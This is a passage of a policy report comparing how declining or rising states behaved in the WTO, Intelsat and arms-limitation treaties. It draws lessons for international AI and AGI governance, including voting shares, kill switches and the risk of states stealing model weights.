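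The United States obstructed the organisation from within, remaining a member and keeping its access to other countries' markets. A government that loses a case can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which leaves the ruling without legal force. Washington thus freed itself from most adverse rulings without giving notice of withdrawal or bearing its consequences. A declining state might find the same tactic attractive in an AI organisation that appointed inspectors by consensus.

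The American economy has declined relative to China's. When China joined the WTO in 2001, its economy was about an eighth the size of America's and it ranked sixth in goods trade. By 2014, its economy was about three-fifths the size of America's and it ranked first. According to Chatham House (2025), many in Washington concluded that China had not played by the rules. In its first trade agenda, the Trump administration complained that the system had been great for China but had not produced the same results for the United States.

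But American complaints about the Appellate Body are older than the alarm about China. Officials of both parties had objected since the early 2000s that it was inventing obligations, especially when it ruled against how the United States calculated duties on goods sold below a fair price. Many of those cases involved allies such as Japan, South Korea and the EU. The United States had lost control over how the judges read the rules, and American officials would have resented that even if China had stayed poor. The decision to block appeals fits this explanation better than it fits alarm about China, since blocking them does nothing in particular to slow Chinese exports.

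In 2020 the EU, China and other members partly replaced the missing court by setting up an interim appeals system among themselves, much as Snidal's argument would predict. The United States, which caused the problem, has not joined, so the system does not cover disputes with it.

### Whether decline drove American disengagement

Heinkelmann-Wild and Schütte (2025) argue in *Bound to Retreat* that since the end of the Cold War, well before Trump, the United States has gradually withdrawn from the order it built. They attribute this to its decline relative to China, its loss of control over international institutions and growing doubt at home about liberal internationalism. They examine the WTO and NATO, and they warn America's partners against waiting for Trump to leave office.

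Events have so far supported the warning. Stokes expected in 2018 that American elites would try to "snap back" to the old policy after Trump because the United States still gained so much from leading. Biden returned to the Paris climate agreement and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, but not to the Iran nuclear deal or the Treaty on Open Skies. Trump began a second round of withdrawals in 2025, followed by a mass withdrawal in 2026.

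It is harder to say how much of this was due to decline itself. The main difficulty for that explanation is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. The Obama administration promoted it partly to tie Asian economies to the United States and reduce their dependence on China, which was not a member. A leading state worried about being overtaken should have kept the agreement. The United States had also shaped many of its rules, so it had not lost control of it. Yet Trump withdrew in January 2017, days after taking office and before Congress had ratified it. The other eleven countries brought a revised version into force without the United States.

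Of the three causes, only domestic doubt clearly points towards leaving in both cases. Hillary Clinton also opposed the agreement in 2016, and competition from Chinese imports had eliminated jobs in manufacturing regions that mattered in the election. Decline could still have contributed indirectly, if China's growth hurt American voters and they then turned against all trade agreements, including one meant to contain China. But concern about rank cannot explain the timing, because Obama shared it and continued to support the trading system.

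The three causes are also hard to separate. The United States lost influence in the WTO partly because China, India and Brazil had become strong enough to refuse its proposals. A study of NATO and the WTO can show that all three causes were present, but not what would have happened with only one or two.

Writing alone, Heinkelmann-Wild suggests that the leading state often leaves institutions because its strength gives it alternatives, and is especially likely to leave those it cannot control. This is hard to reconcile with decline as a cause. In his ExitUS dataset, American exits were as frequent in Bill Clinton's second term, when no other country came close to American power, as in Trump's first. If decline removed America's alternatives, the country might even leave less often.

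The Trans-Pacific Partnership suggests that if voters in a declining leading state turn against an AI treaty, the state will not stay in it just because the treaty holds back a rival.

### Which parts of AI governance a leader might stop funding

Governing AI requires several services that somebody has to pay for, and only some of them are public goods. States can often exclude others from a benefit, as Stone and colleagues point out for trade, although exclusion has its own cost. The table shows how the theory might apply to an AI arrangement whose leader is in relative decline.

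| Service | Is it a public good? | Does the cost grow with the AI industry? | What a declining leader might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Yes | Not necessarily | Keep funding it, unless it resents helping rivals |
| Testing of models | Partly, since members can keep results to themselves | Yes | Test only its own and its allies' models |
| Incident reporting | Partly, since members can restrict warnings, but a repair may protect everyone | Slightly | Keep receiving warnings and report less |
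| Inspection and punishment of violators | Yes, if compliance makes everyone safer | Yes | Demand that others pay |
| Computing power and access to models | No | Yes | Reserve them for friendly countries |

Discovering a safety technique costs the same whether ten countries use it or a hundred. If the leader's economy is still growing, it has at least as much reason to pay for the work as before. Research that also helps rivals build more capable models is an exception, and the leader may keep it secret whether or not it is in decline.

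Inspection is closer to the last column of the earlier worked example. More data centres need more inspectors, so the cost rises as the industry grows, while the leader's share of the benefit falls. Punishing violators is also expensive, because a country that cuts off trade with a cheat loses that trade itself. A declining leader would probably stop funding these services first, which would make the treaty easier to cheat on.

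Incident reporting costs little money, but governments dislike the embarrassment and the risk of revealing secrets. The country with the most laboratories has the most to reveal. As its share of the industry fell, it would supply a smaller share of the reports and learn more from everyone else's. Relative decline could therefore make reporting more attractive to it, at least while the other members reported honestly.

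Hegemonic stability theory is least informative about restraint. If any one country could cause a disaster by training a dangerous model, everyone benefits when all countries refrain from training one, but the leader cannot secure that benefit by refraining alone. However much it spends, the others remain exposed to the least careful member. A leader could pay to maintain an AI treaty, and the treaty could still fail because another state broke it.

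Chips, computing power and access to models are useful to a leading state because it can withhold them. Krasner described how a dominant state offers access to its market to draw others into an open trading system, and the United States could likewise offer computing power to draw countries into an AI governance arrangement. It would probably keep doing so after it had stopped paying for inspections, since each transfer gives it influence over a particular country. Members that depended on this supply would have reason to worry about their own position, but little reason to expect the supply to end soon.

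If the United States withdrew its support, the outcome would depend on whether other states took the lead, as Heinkelmann-Wild argues is true of abandoned institutions generally. China has already founded an AI organisation in Shanghai and could pay for shared testing or research there, on terms that suited Beijing. Washington's allies might form a separate group. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) expects the wider American retreat to leave overlapping regional orders with weak universal institutions between them, and considers outright collapse less likely. Regional bodies could still test models, but they would be much less useful for warning a rival bloc about an accident or checking whether it was training something forbidden.

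## Members that lose control of a jointly owned system

From 1964 the members of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, jointly owned a global network of communications satellites. The United States led Intelsat's creation and at first held a majority of the votes, but it lost that majority in 1973. In 1984 it decided to let private companies compete with Intelsat. States have not yet built an AI system together, so Intelsat is one of the closest tests of what a founder does when its share shrinks.

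### From majority to minority owner

The US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and a satellite network that reached developing countries. It had the technology to build the network alone. But Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, explains that a purely American system would have spoiled the propaganda victory, and that other countries had to build or permit the ground stations. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a global system with foreign partners.

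COMSAT managed the network under the interim agreement of 1964, which based votes on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. Calls between the mainland and places such as Hawaii counted, which helped raise the American share to 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (83% of 60.1 is 49.9, so this minimum must have been based on a starting share nearer 61%.)

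The allies had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. For budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so their votes and the American votes were then enough, and the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

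Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't build one, and accepted American control in return for a promise to negotiate new terms later. The Americans had agreed in advance to lose influence in exchange for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite, but they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

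The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) set the new terms. From February 1973, each member's investment share was based on its use of the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. The board could pass a proposal with two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three governors, however many votes those three held. Even a member with 40% therefore needed three other governors to block a proposal. COMSAT's management contract ended in 1979. By about 1984 the American share had fallen to 24%, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*, though COMSAT was still the largest voter.

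| Year | American share of votes | What the United States could block |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60.1% | Any decision, alone |
| 1973 | At most 40% | A board decision, with three other governors |
| About 1984 | 24% | A board decision, with at least three other governors who held more than 9% of the votes |

### Competing without leaving

At first the United States defended Intelsat's monopoly. In 1965 it prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside the Intelsat system, when its allies had no launchers of their own. Other members were the first to set up systems outside Intelsat. France and Germany launched a regional satellite in 1974, and Indonesia, the Arab states and a group of European countries later had their own systems. The 1971 agreement required members to consult Intelsat about such plans, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. It approved these systems,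 mostly because it expected them to divert little traffic.

American companies then asked to compete on a larger scale. Orion applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in March 1983, and four others had followed by the end of May 1984, according to the FCC. The commission held the applications while the Reagan administration decided on its policy. In *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* of November 28, 1984, Reagan (1984) declared separate satellite systems to be "required in the national interest". He also ordered officials to consult Intelsat about them, as the agreement required.

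The FCC initially limited the competition. Its 1985 order allowed the new systems to carry television and private business lines but barred them from connecting to the public telephone and telex networks, which supplied Intelsat's core revenue. The restriction mattered because Intelsat depended heavily on telephone calls and on the Atlantic region, which used about two-thirds of its circuits, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*.

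Under the 1971 agreement, members were to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the agreement didn't define the term. The US regulator, the FCC, wrote its own definition, which counted harm as significant only if Intelsat could expect to earn less on its capital than a risk-free investment would pay. The United States also opposed fixed numerical tests within Intelsat. It was therefore deciding how much harm competition could do to Intelsat while also wanting that competition.

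*Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that Intelsat's competition in international telephone service came mainly from undersea fibre-optic cables rather than rival satellites. The treaty status that had once helped Intelsat was still a privilege, but it had also become a handicap. Many members thought that Intelsat's duty to serve every country at the same prices made it hard to compete. But GAO pointed out that many of the telecommunications bodies that owned Intelsat also decided which rivals could enter their home markets.

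Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company, partly because its intergovernmental decision-making was too slow. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which tied the company's American licences to the terms of its privatisation. The European Commission warned that this might conflict with trade rules, but no formal dispute followed. In July 2001 Intelsat moved nearly all its financial assets to a company in Bermuda, in which COMSAT held 21.8% of the shares, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). A small treaty organisation remained to check that the company kept poorer countries connected. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* reported that developing countries had worried about losing basic services.

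The United States undermined Intelsat's monopoly without leaving the organisation, although any member could leave on three months' notice. It licensed competitors at home and later used access to its market to shape Intelsat's privatisation. With less than a quarter of the shares, it had more influence through its licences than through its votes. But Intelsat had chosen to privatise before the US passed the ORBIT Act, so the law affected the terms more than the decision.

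### Why the United States turned against the monopoly

Declining power is a possible explanation, since the American share of votes had fallen from 60% to 24%. A member with a smaller share loses less by harming a joint system. Suppose that competition would cost Intelsat's owners 100 and bring other American companies and customers a gain of 40. The United States would lose 60 to gain that 40 if it owned 60% of Intelsat, but only 24 if it owned 24%. The previous section made a similar argument about leaders that no longer gain enough from a regime to sustain it.

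The timing fits this explanation less well. The United States lost its majority more than ten years before the 1984 decision, and it had expected to lose it since 1964. Its share of world output was rising in the early 1980s, partly because the dollar was strong. It also did not ask for its old voting share back. COMSAT, which owned the American stake, wanted tighter limits on the new competitors than the FCC chose. Some Americans therefore stood to gain and others to lose, and the government sided with those who wanted to enter the market.

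The end of the Cold War may explain why the United States was later willing to give up the intergovernmental organisation, but it cannot explain the earlier decision, which was made five years before the Berlin Wall fell. Forethought attributes the privatisation to competition and to the reduced value of winning over developing countries with satellites.

Commercial competition best explains both the 1984 decision and the privatisation. In 1984, private companies were ready to invest, and the US government favoured competition in telecommunications generally. By 1997, according to US official Gleason, the satellite organisations themselves considered commercial satellites and cables a threat to their future. Decline probably made the 1984 decision easier, because COMSAT's smaller stake left the United States with less to lose, but there is little sign that decline was the motive.

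A joint AI project could face the same problem if a member's companies wanted to sell AI on their own. That member's government might then stop protecting the project, even if the country was not in decline.

### Proposals for a jointly owned AGI project

MacAskill turned the Intelsat model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he is unsure about many of the details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their role in making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

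The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four of the nine founders, could block a major decision.

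Private investors could buy equity but would have no votes. If they bought the entire 23% and only the remaining equity carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would be just enough for a two-thirds majority, so only the rule that six founders must agree would protect the allies.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and oversight to ensure that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Intelsat only required members to consult before building a competing system. But the draft does not list approval of outside training as a major decision. If it counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could use its 52% to license its own companies, much as it did in 1985. Adding it to the list would close this gap.

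Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking the system for itself. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so dividing the weights would protect a stored copy better than one in use.

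The draft treaty is temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would renegotiate its terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting helped America's partners at Intelsat because they expected to catch up. In an AGI project, the United States might be much further ahead by the time members renegotiated, and partners that had accepted weak terms could end up with worse ones.

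MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, think the first AGI project might effectively become a world government, so they prefer fixed voting weights. Otherwise, a country could gain votes by rapidly expanding its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed weights would also protect a member whose economy fell behind. Under Intelsat's formula, a country that used the system less than others would lose votes year by year. But rising members might come to resent fixed weights, which MacAskill and Hadshar recognise could become very disproportionate.

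Governments and individuals could instead buy shares in ordinary AI companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that this would be quicker to arrange than a new international organisation and would rely on property laws that already work. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Data centres in several countries would make seizure harder, and wealthy American shareholders would have a reason to oppose it.

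| | Intelsat after 1973 | MacAskill's draft treaty | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Follow use, with a 40% cap | 52% for the United States | Follow shares, with possible limits on foreign holdings |
| Building a competing system | Allowed after consultation | Needs approval above a size limit | Allowed, though governments may hinder competitors |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | No stated procedure | Sell the shares |

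Bostrom's model would suit a declining country that mainly wanted income, which could sell its shares without breaking a treaty. A country that wanted access to the technology would have less protection. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict exports of its best AI for security reasons, and that large profits would make the company a tempting political target. The temptation might grow if the host were also declining and needed the money.

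### How an AI project would differ from a satellite network

A country that left Intelsat could still buy satellite capacity, because the 1971 agreement set the same rates for all applicants. Under MacAskill's draft, a country that trained forbidden models would lose access to the project's AI and to all AI-related trade. This penalty gives members a strong reason to obey, but it also makes it hard for a dissatisfied member to leave.

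The agreement also exempted satellites that served only national security, and armed forces built their own. A similar exemption for AI would defeat the ban on rival training, since a model that plans military operations may also be able to run a business or do AI research. But without an exemption, governments would have to trust a foreign-owned project with their most secret work, which is why Forethought suggests limiting full access to a small group of allies.

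The United States would also need its partners more in AI than it did in Intelsat. In the 1960s it was far ahead in satellite technology, and the Europeans could offer little that it could not make itself. Its dependence on foreign chipmaking suppliers gives the allies more bargaining power in AI, although it might also make the negotiations take longer than the two years needed for Intelsat.

The declining members would probably be different too. At Intelsat, the United States was the largest owner, and its share fell while those of several smaller owners rose. If AI grows as in the American-lead scenario described earlier, the smaller owners would decline relative to the United States, which would have both the votes and the growing economy. Intelsat's history is weak evidence of how Britain or Japan would react to that. The stakes would also be higher. The United States lost some influence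 over a telephone and television network that could not give any owner power over the rest, whereas a partner shut out of an AGI project might fear for its independence.

### What a falling member could do

A declining member could start by demanding new terms, but the others would listen only if they needed something from it. The Netherlands could use its chipmaking machines to seek a larger share today, but New Zealand has no similar leverage. Members would hesitate to reopen the treaty if others might then demand concessions from them. The United States could block any change, since amendments to MacAskill's draft need two-thirds of the votes.

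Vetoes would be most useful to the United States, which could block major decisions alone, and to groups of four founders. A single smaller founder would have no veto. Delays would hurt the member that caused them, which would deter obstruction. If China were catching up, an owner that blocked the next model would weaken its own position too. The deterrent is weaker if existing models keep running and paying out during the deadlock. Intelsat reduced the problem by letting a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, so one or two large owners could not hold up the others.

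The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold chipmaking equipment, materials or parts. Forethought lists this among the threats that could persuade the United States to join an international project. Withholding them would slow new chip production but leave existing data centres running, so it would be a poor response to an emergency. Refusing to service installed machines might work faster. Washington could retaliate, since ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California. The supplier would also lose sales and give its partners a reason to develop substitutes.

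The United States agreed to launch the Franco-German satellites of the 1970s only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the European case for building a launcher, and Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. Chipmaking machines are probably harder to replace than rockets were, but advanced AI might shorten the work of replacing them.

Energy would give most members only local leverage. A government could cut the power to data centres on its own soil, and Canada could restrict the electricity it sells to the United States. But the United States generates nearly all of its own electricity, so losing imports would not stop its half of the project. Backup generators could keep a foreign data centre running through a short interruption. A host that cut the power would also lose its own access to those computers, and the other members would be unlikely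 to build there again.

Copying the weights would be easiest for a member whose companies or officials ran the system, most likely the United States. Other members hosting data centres could try through staff or physical access. Dividing the encryption keys would make this harder, and a thief would risk expulsion and the loss of AI trade. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it. Since open models are only months behind the frontier, a stolen copy of an ordinary model would soon lose much of its value. A model that could improve itself would be far more tempting to steal, and punishment could not undo the copying.

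Seizing hardware would favour the largest host. The United States would host half of the project's computing power, while the eight other founders would host an average of about 6% each. Bostrom sees seizure by other hosts as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Kill switches could make captured chips useless, but if any founder could use one alone, a declining member could threaten to shut down the whole project. Bostrom mentions an alternative that would require several parties to agree to a shutdown. This would prevent blackmail by one member but make it harder for a single ally to stop an American takeover.

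A host that seizes an asset might still need parts of the business that are elsewhere. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it overrule decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the Chinese factory where Nexperia finished most of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order.

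## Arms-limitation treaties under shifting power, from 1922 to 2026

Arms-limitation treaties are the nearest precedent for a cap on AI development, because they restrict what rivals may build while the rivals' economies grow at different speeds. States have signed enough of them since 1922 to allow a comparison between members that defected and members that stayed. Each case below covers whether the state was declining or believed it would, whether the treaty slowed or sped up that decline, what form any defection took, and what else could explain the decision.

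### How a limit can protect the weaker side

In an open arms race, the ratio between two arsenals eventually depends on what each side spends. Suppose a state has output Y₁ and spends a share m₁ of it on some weapon, while its rival has output Y₂ and spends a share m₂. If the weapon costs the same in both countries, the ratio of their arsenals tends towards

m₁Y₁ / m₂Y₂

An arms treaty protects a declining state if it fixes a higher ratio of that state's arms to its rival's than the state could sustain without the treaty. A state with a third of its rival's output would have to spend three times as large a share of its output as its rival does to stay equal, and a treaty that allows both sides equal numbers of weapons spares it that expense.

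| State and treaty | Output relative to America's | Permitted weapons relative to America's | Share of output needed to keep that ratio in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Washington treaty, 1922 | About a third | 100% | About 3 times America's |
| Japan, Washington treaty, by 1934 | About 22% | 60% | About 2.7 times America's |
| Soviet Union, START, 1991 | About a third | 100% | About 3 times America's |
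| Russia, New START, 2010 | About a fifth | 100% | About 5 times America's |

The output figures are rough and adjust for local prices. The first three rest on the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates.

The treaty's protection is worth little to a declining state if the stronger state would not have built the weapons even without it (a small m₂ in the formula), or if the declining state's most dangerous rival has not signed. In the terms of the earlier section on bargaining, such a treaty permits the decline instead of freezing it.

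### Britain accepts parity

Britain had been in relative industrial decline for decades before 1922. By 1913 it produced a quarter as much steel as the United States, as Hall notes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982). During the First World War the United States began building a new generation of battleships, and President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world".

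British leaders hated the idea of losing first place at sea. John Maurer of the US Naval War College recounts in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Prime Minister David Lloyd George "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas". But he also told colleagues in December 1920 that a naval race would pit Britain against the country with the greatest resources in the world, and that Washington might demand harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debt. When the Americans proposed naval limits a year later, his government quickly agreed.

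The treaty covered capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), it allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each in the long run, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain could at first keep 580,450 tons, 16% more than the 500,650 the United States could keep, and would drop to parity as both navies replaced their old ships.

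The treaty slowed Britain's decline. Hall concludes that competitive building would have ended in American superiority, and that the treaties let Britain give up naval supremacy with little friction. Britain kept to the limits until they expired at the end of 1936, and it worked harder than any other signatory to replace them.

Britain had other reasons to sign. Its output fell by 9.7% in 1921, and the owners of its largest newspapers were attacking naval spending. These pressures would have made an agreement that saved money attractive even if Britain had not been in long-term decline.

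The protection may also have been less valuable than Lloyd George thought. The US Congress had already voted for a conference to cut naval spending, and it would probably never have paid for the whole American building programme. The powers did not limit smaller warships until 1930, and the United States stayed well below its allowance for years. The pause also reduced Britain's shipbuilding capacity, which the tonnage figures do not measure. Naval shipbuilders closed or turned to merchant ships until Vickers-Armstrong was the only supplier of heavy naval armaments. Equal tonnage also favoured the United States, which could concentrate its fleet while Britain had to spread its ships across an empire.

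### Japan leaves a treaty that restrained its strongest rival

Japan also gained from the limits of 1922. Its naval budget had risen from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that Japan could not keep up that pace. He also saw that mutual limits would reduce the threat from the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His planners wanted 70% of American strength. Katō accepted 60% in return for a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest naval power in its own region.

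The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed the United States 526,200 tons of these ships and Japan 367,050, or about 70% as much. Hall reports that at the end of 1933 Japan had built to within 600 tons of its limit, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. If both shortfalls were in those three types of ship, Japan had about 99% as much tonnage in them as the United States.

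In March 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt began to close the gap by signing the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised 102 more warships, though Congress still had to fund them. Japan could now expect its naval strength to fall from near equality with America's to 70% of it, without America violating any treaty. The decline was only in naval strength, since Japan's economy was gaining on America's at the time.

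If the United States chose to race, leaving the treaty would make that decline worse, because only the treaty capped the American fleet. In the earlier model of treaty compliance, a member that expects to lose ground whether it stays or leaves has no more reason to leave than before. Japan left anyway. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, over three times what the London treaty had allowed Japan in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Congress was responding more to Germany's conquest of France than to Japan, but the decision showed how much the United States could build.

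Japan cheated on the treaty before withdrawing from it. In the 1920s it laid down cruisers that it declared at 10,000 tons but that reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. It scheduled many ships for completion in 1937, just after the limits would end, and secretly designed the Yamato class, battleships nearly twice as large as the treaty allowed. The withdrawal was lawful. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints the formal notice of December 1934, which ended the treaty after December 31, 1936.

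The Japanese government's stated reason was status. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* demanded an end to the ratio system and proposed abolishing or strictly limiting "aggressive war vessels". US Secretary of State Hull answered that states with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). When Japan walked out of the follow-up conference in January 1936, its spokesman told reporters both that the ratio was unfair and that America's building up to the treaty limits "causes uneasiness in Japan" (quoted in *Naval Policy*).

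A third explanation is domestic politics. Naval officers who opposed the limits took control of the navy in 1933 and forced supporters of the London treaty to retire early. The navy ministry campaigned for public support from the middle of that year, according to *Return to great power competition*. In 1936, rebel soldiers murdered Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo, who had resisted higher military spending.

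The timing does not settle which explanation is best, because the American programme and the takeover of the navy both happened between Japan's two demands. In 1932 Japan asked for ratios of 11 to 8 in battleships and 12 to 10 in heavy cruisers, and a year later its admirals insisted on full equality. Japanese officers had resented the treaty ratio since 1922, however, so fear of American shipbuilding probably strengthened an existing campaign.

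### Two Soviet treaties, only one with inspectors

The Soviet Union was not in decline when it decided to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s its economy was about 44% the size of America's, its peak on Maddison's estimates, and it was catching up in nuclear missiles. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

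Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, including several plants that could make thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order.

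A new organisation called Biopreparat hid much of this work behind civilian biotechnology and drug companies. It cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, which *Nuclear blindness* describes as modest beside the cost of nuclear weapons research. Western governments had suspicions but got detailed evidence only when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

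Decline cannot explain why the violation began. Secrecy and a powerful group of scientists and generals explain more. The convention did not hold the Soviet Union back relative to the United States, since both had promised to give up the same weapons. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that Moscow's decision to cheat was not affected by a US intelligence operation that had used a double agent to suggest America was secretly continuing its programme.

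By 1987 the Soviet Union was in decline. Its economy had slipped to a little over a third of America's, and its military spending was an enormous burden. Mikhail Gorbachev nevertheless accepted much stricter arms control than any Soviet leader before him. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah.

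The deal removed American Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes, so it was less lopsided than it looks. The START treaty of 1991 then limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, which preserved nuclear equality for the Soviet Union when it could no longer afford an arms race. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) was less favourable to Moscow. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances, such as 20,000 tanks each, so the Soviet side had to cut far more. Before signing, Moscow moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply.

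Decline made these agreements attractive but not inevitable. Gorbachev also wanted to reform the economy and improve relations with the West, and in 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A different leader facing the same decline might have refused foreign inspectors.

The biological programme continued throughout. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing a plan to destroy the programme's stockpiles while keeping the rest of it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to shut the programme down. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. He led the same declining country under the INF Treaty, but that treaty had inspectors and the ban on biological weapons did not. Gorbachev's weakness at home was another difference, since military officials lied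 to him and by 1991 he depended on hardliners. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed, but he may not have ended it either.

Satellites could detect some large violations without inspectors. In 1983 the United States spotted a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk whose location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

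### The United States leaves in 2002 and 2019

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles because each superpower feared that the other might strike first if it could block retaliation. From 1974 each could have one site with up to 100 interceptors. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave.

The United States was rising at the time. Its share of world output at market exchange rates had grown from about a quarter in 1995 to almost a third, and Russia's economy was about 3% as large as America's. The treaty mainly held back the United States, which had the money and technology to build a national defence. Russia, the weaker party, wanted to keep it. This case fits well with the earlier argument that a cap gives the leader more reason to leave as its prospects in an open race improve.

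Bush said the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because North Korea or Iran might soon have long-range missiles. His party had also wanted missile defence since the 1980s. The American system has stayed small, with 44 long-range interceptors in place by 2017, and is better suited to defending against North Korea than against Russia. Russia responded to the withdrawal by dropping START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But it also signed a new agreement to reduce deployed warheads, so the withdrawal did not start an immediate arms race.

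The INF Treaty ended after both sides had turned against it. Its inspections ended in 2001. Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s, and the United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia's economy was recovering quickly when the tests began, so they were not a response to current economic decline. Russian leaders complained that the treaty denied them weapons that several neighbours, including China, were free to build.

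The United States had a similar complaint by 2019. China's economy had grown to about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates. American commanders estimated that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have been illegal under the INF Treaty, but China had never signed it. The treaty with Russia was therefore holding the United States back in its competition with China. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended in August.

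Russia's cheating was the official reason the United States left the INF Treaty, and it would have been enough by itself. Later US actions suggest that China mattered too. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks of leaving, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. If Russia had complied, the United States would have found it much harder to leave, because its European allies valued the treaty.

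### Russia drops the inspections and offers to keep the limits

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023. The treaty had set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact. By 2007 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and NATO had grown from 16 members to 26, including three Baltic states that the treaty did not bind. The ceilings no longer gave Russia equality with NATO, and other provisions restricted where Russia could station troops on its own territory.

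An adapted version of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe would have replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia had lost most of its military position in the 1990s, when it was too weak to object. It defected in December 2007, once it had partly recovered, in a year when its economy grew by more than 8%. It also wanted freedom to use force near its borders, and it invaded Georgia eight months after defecting.

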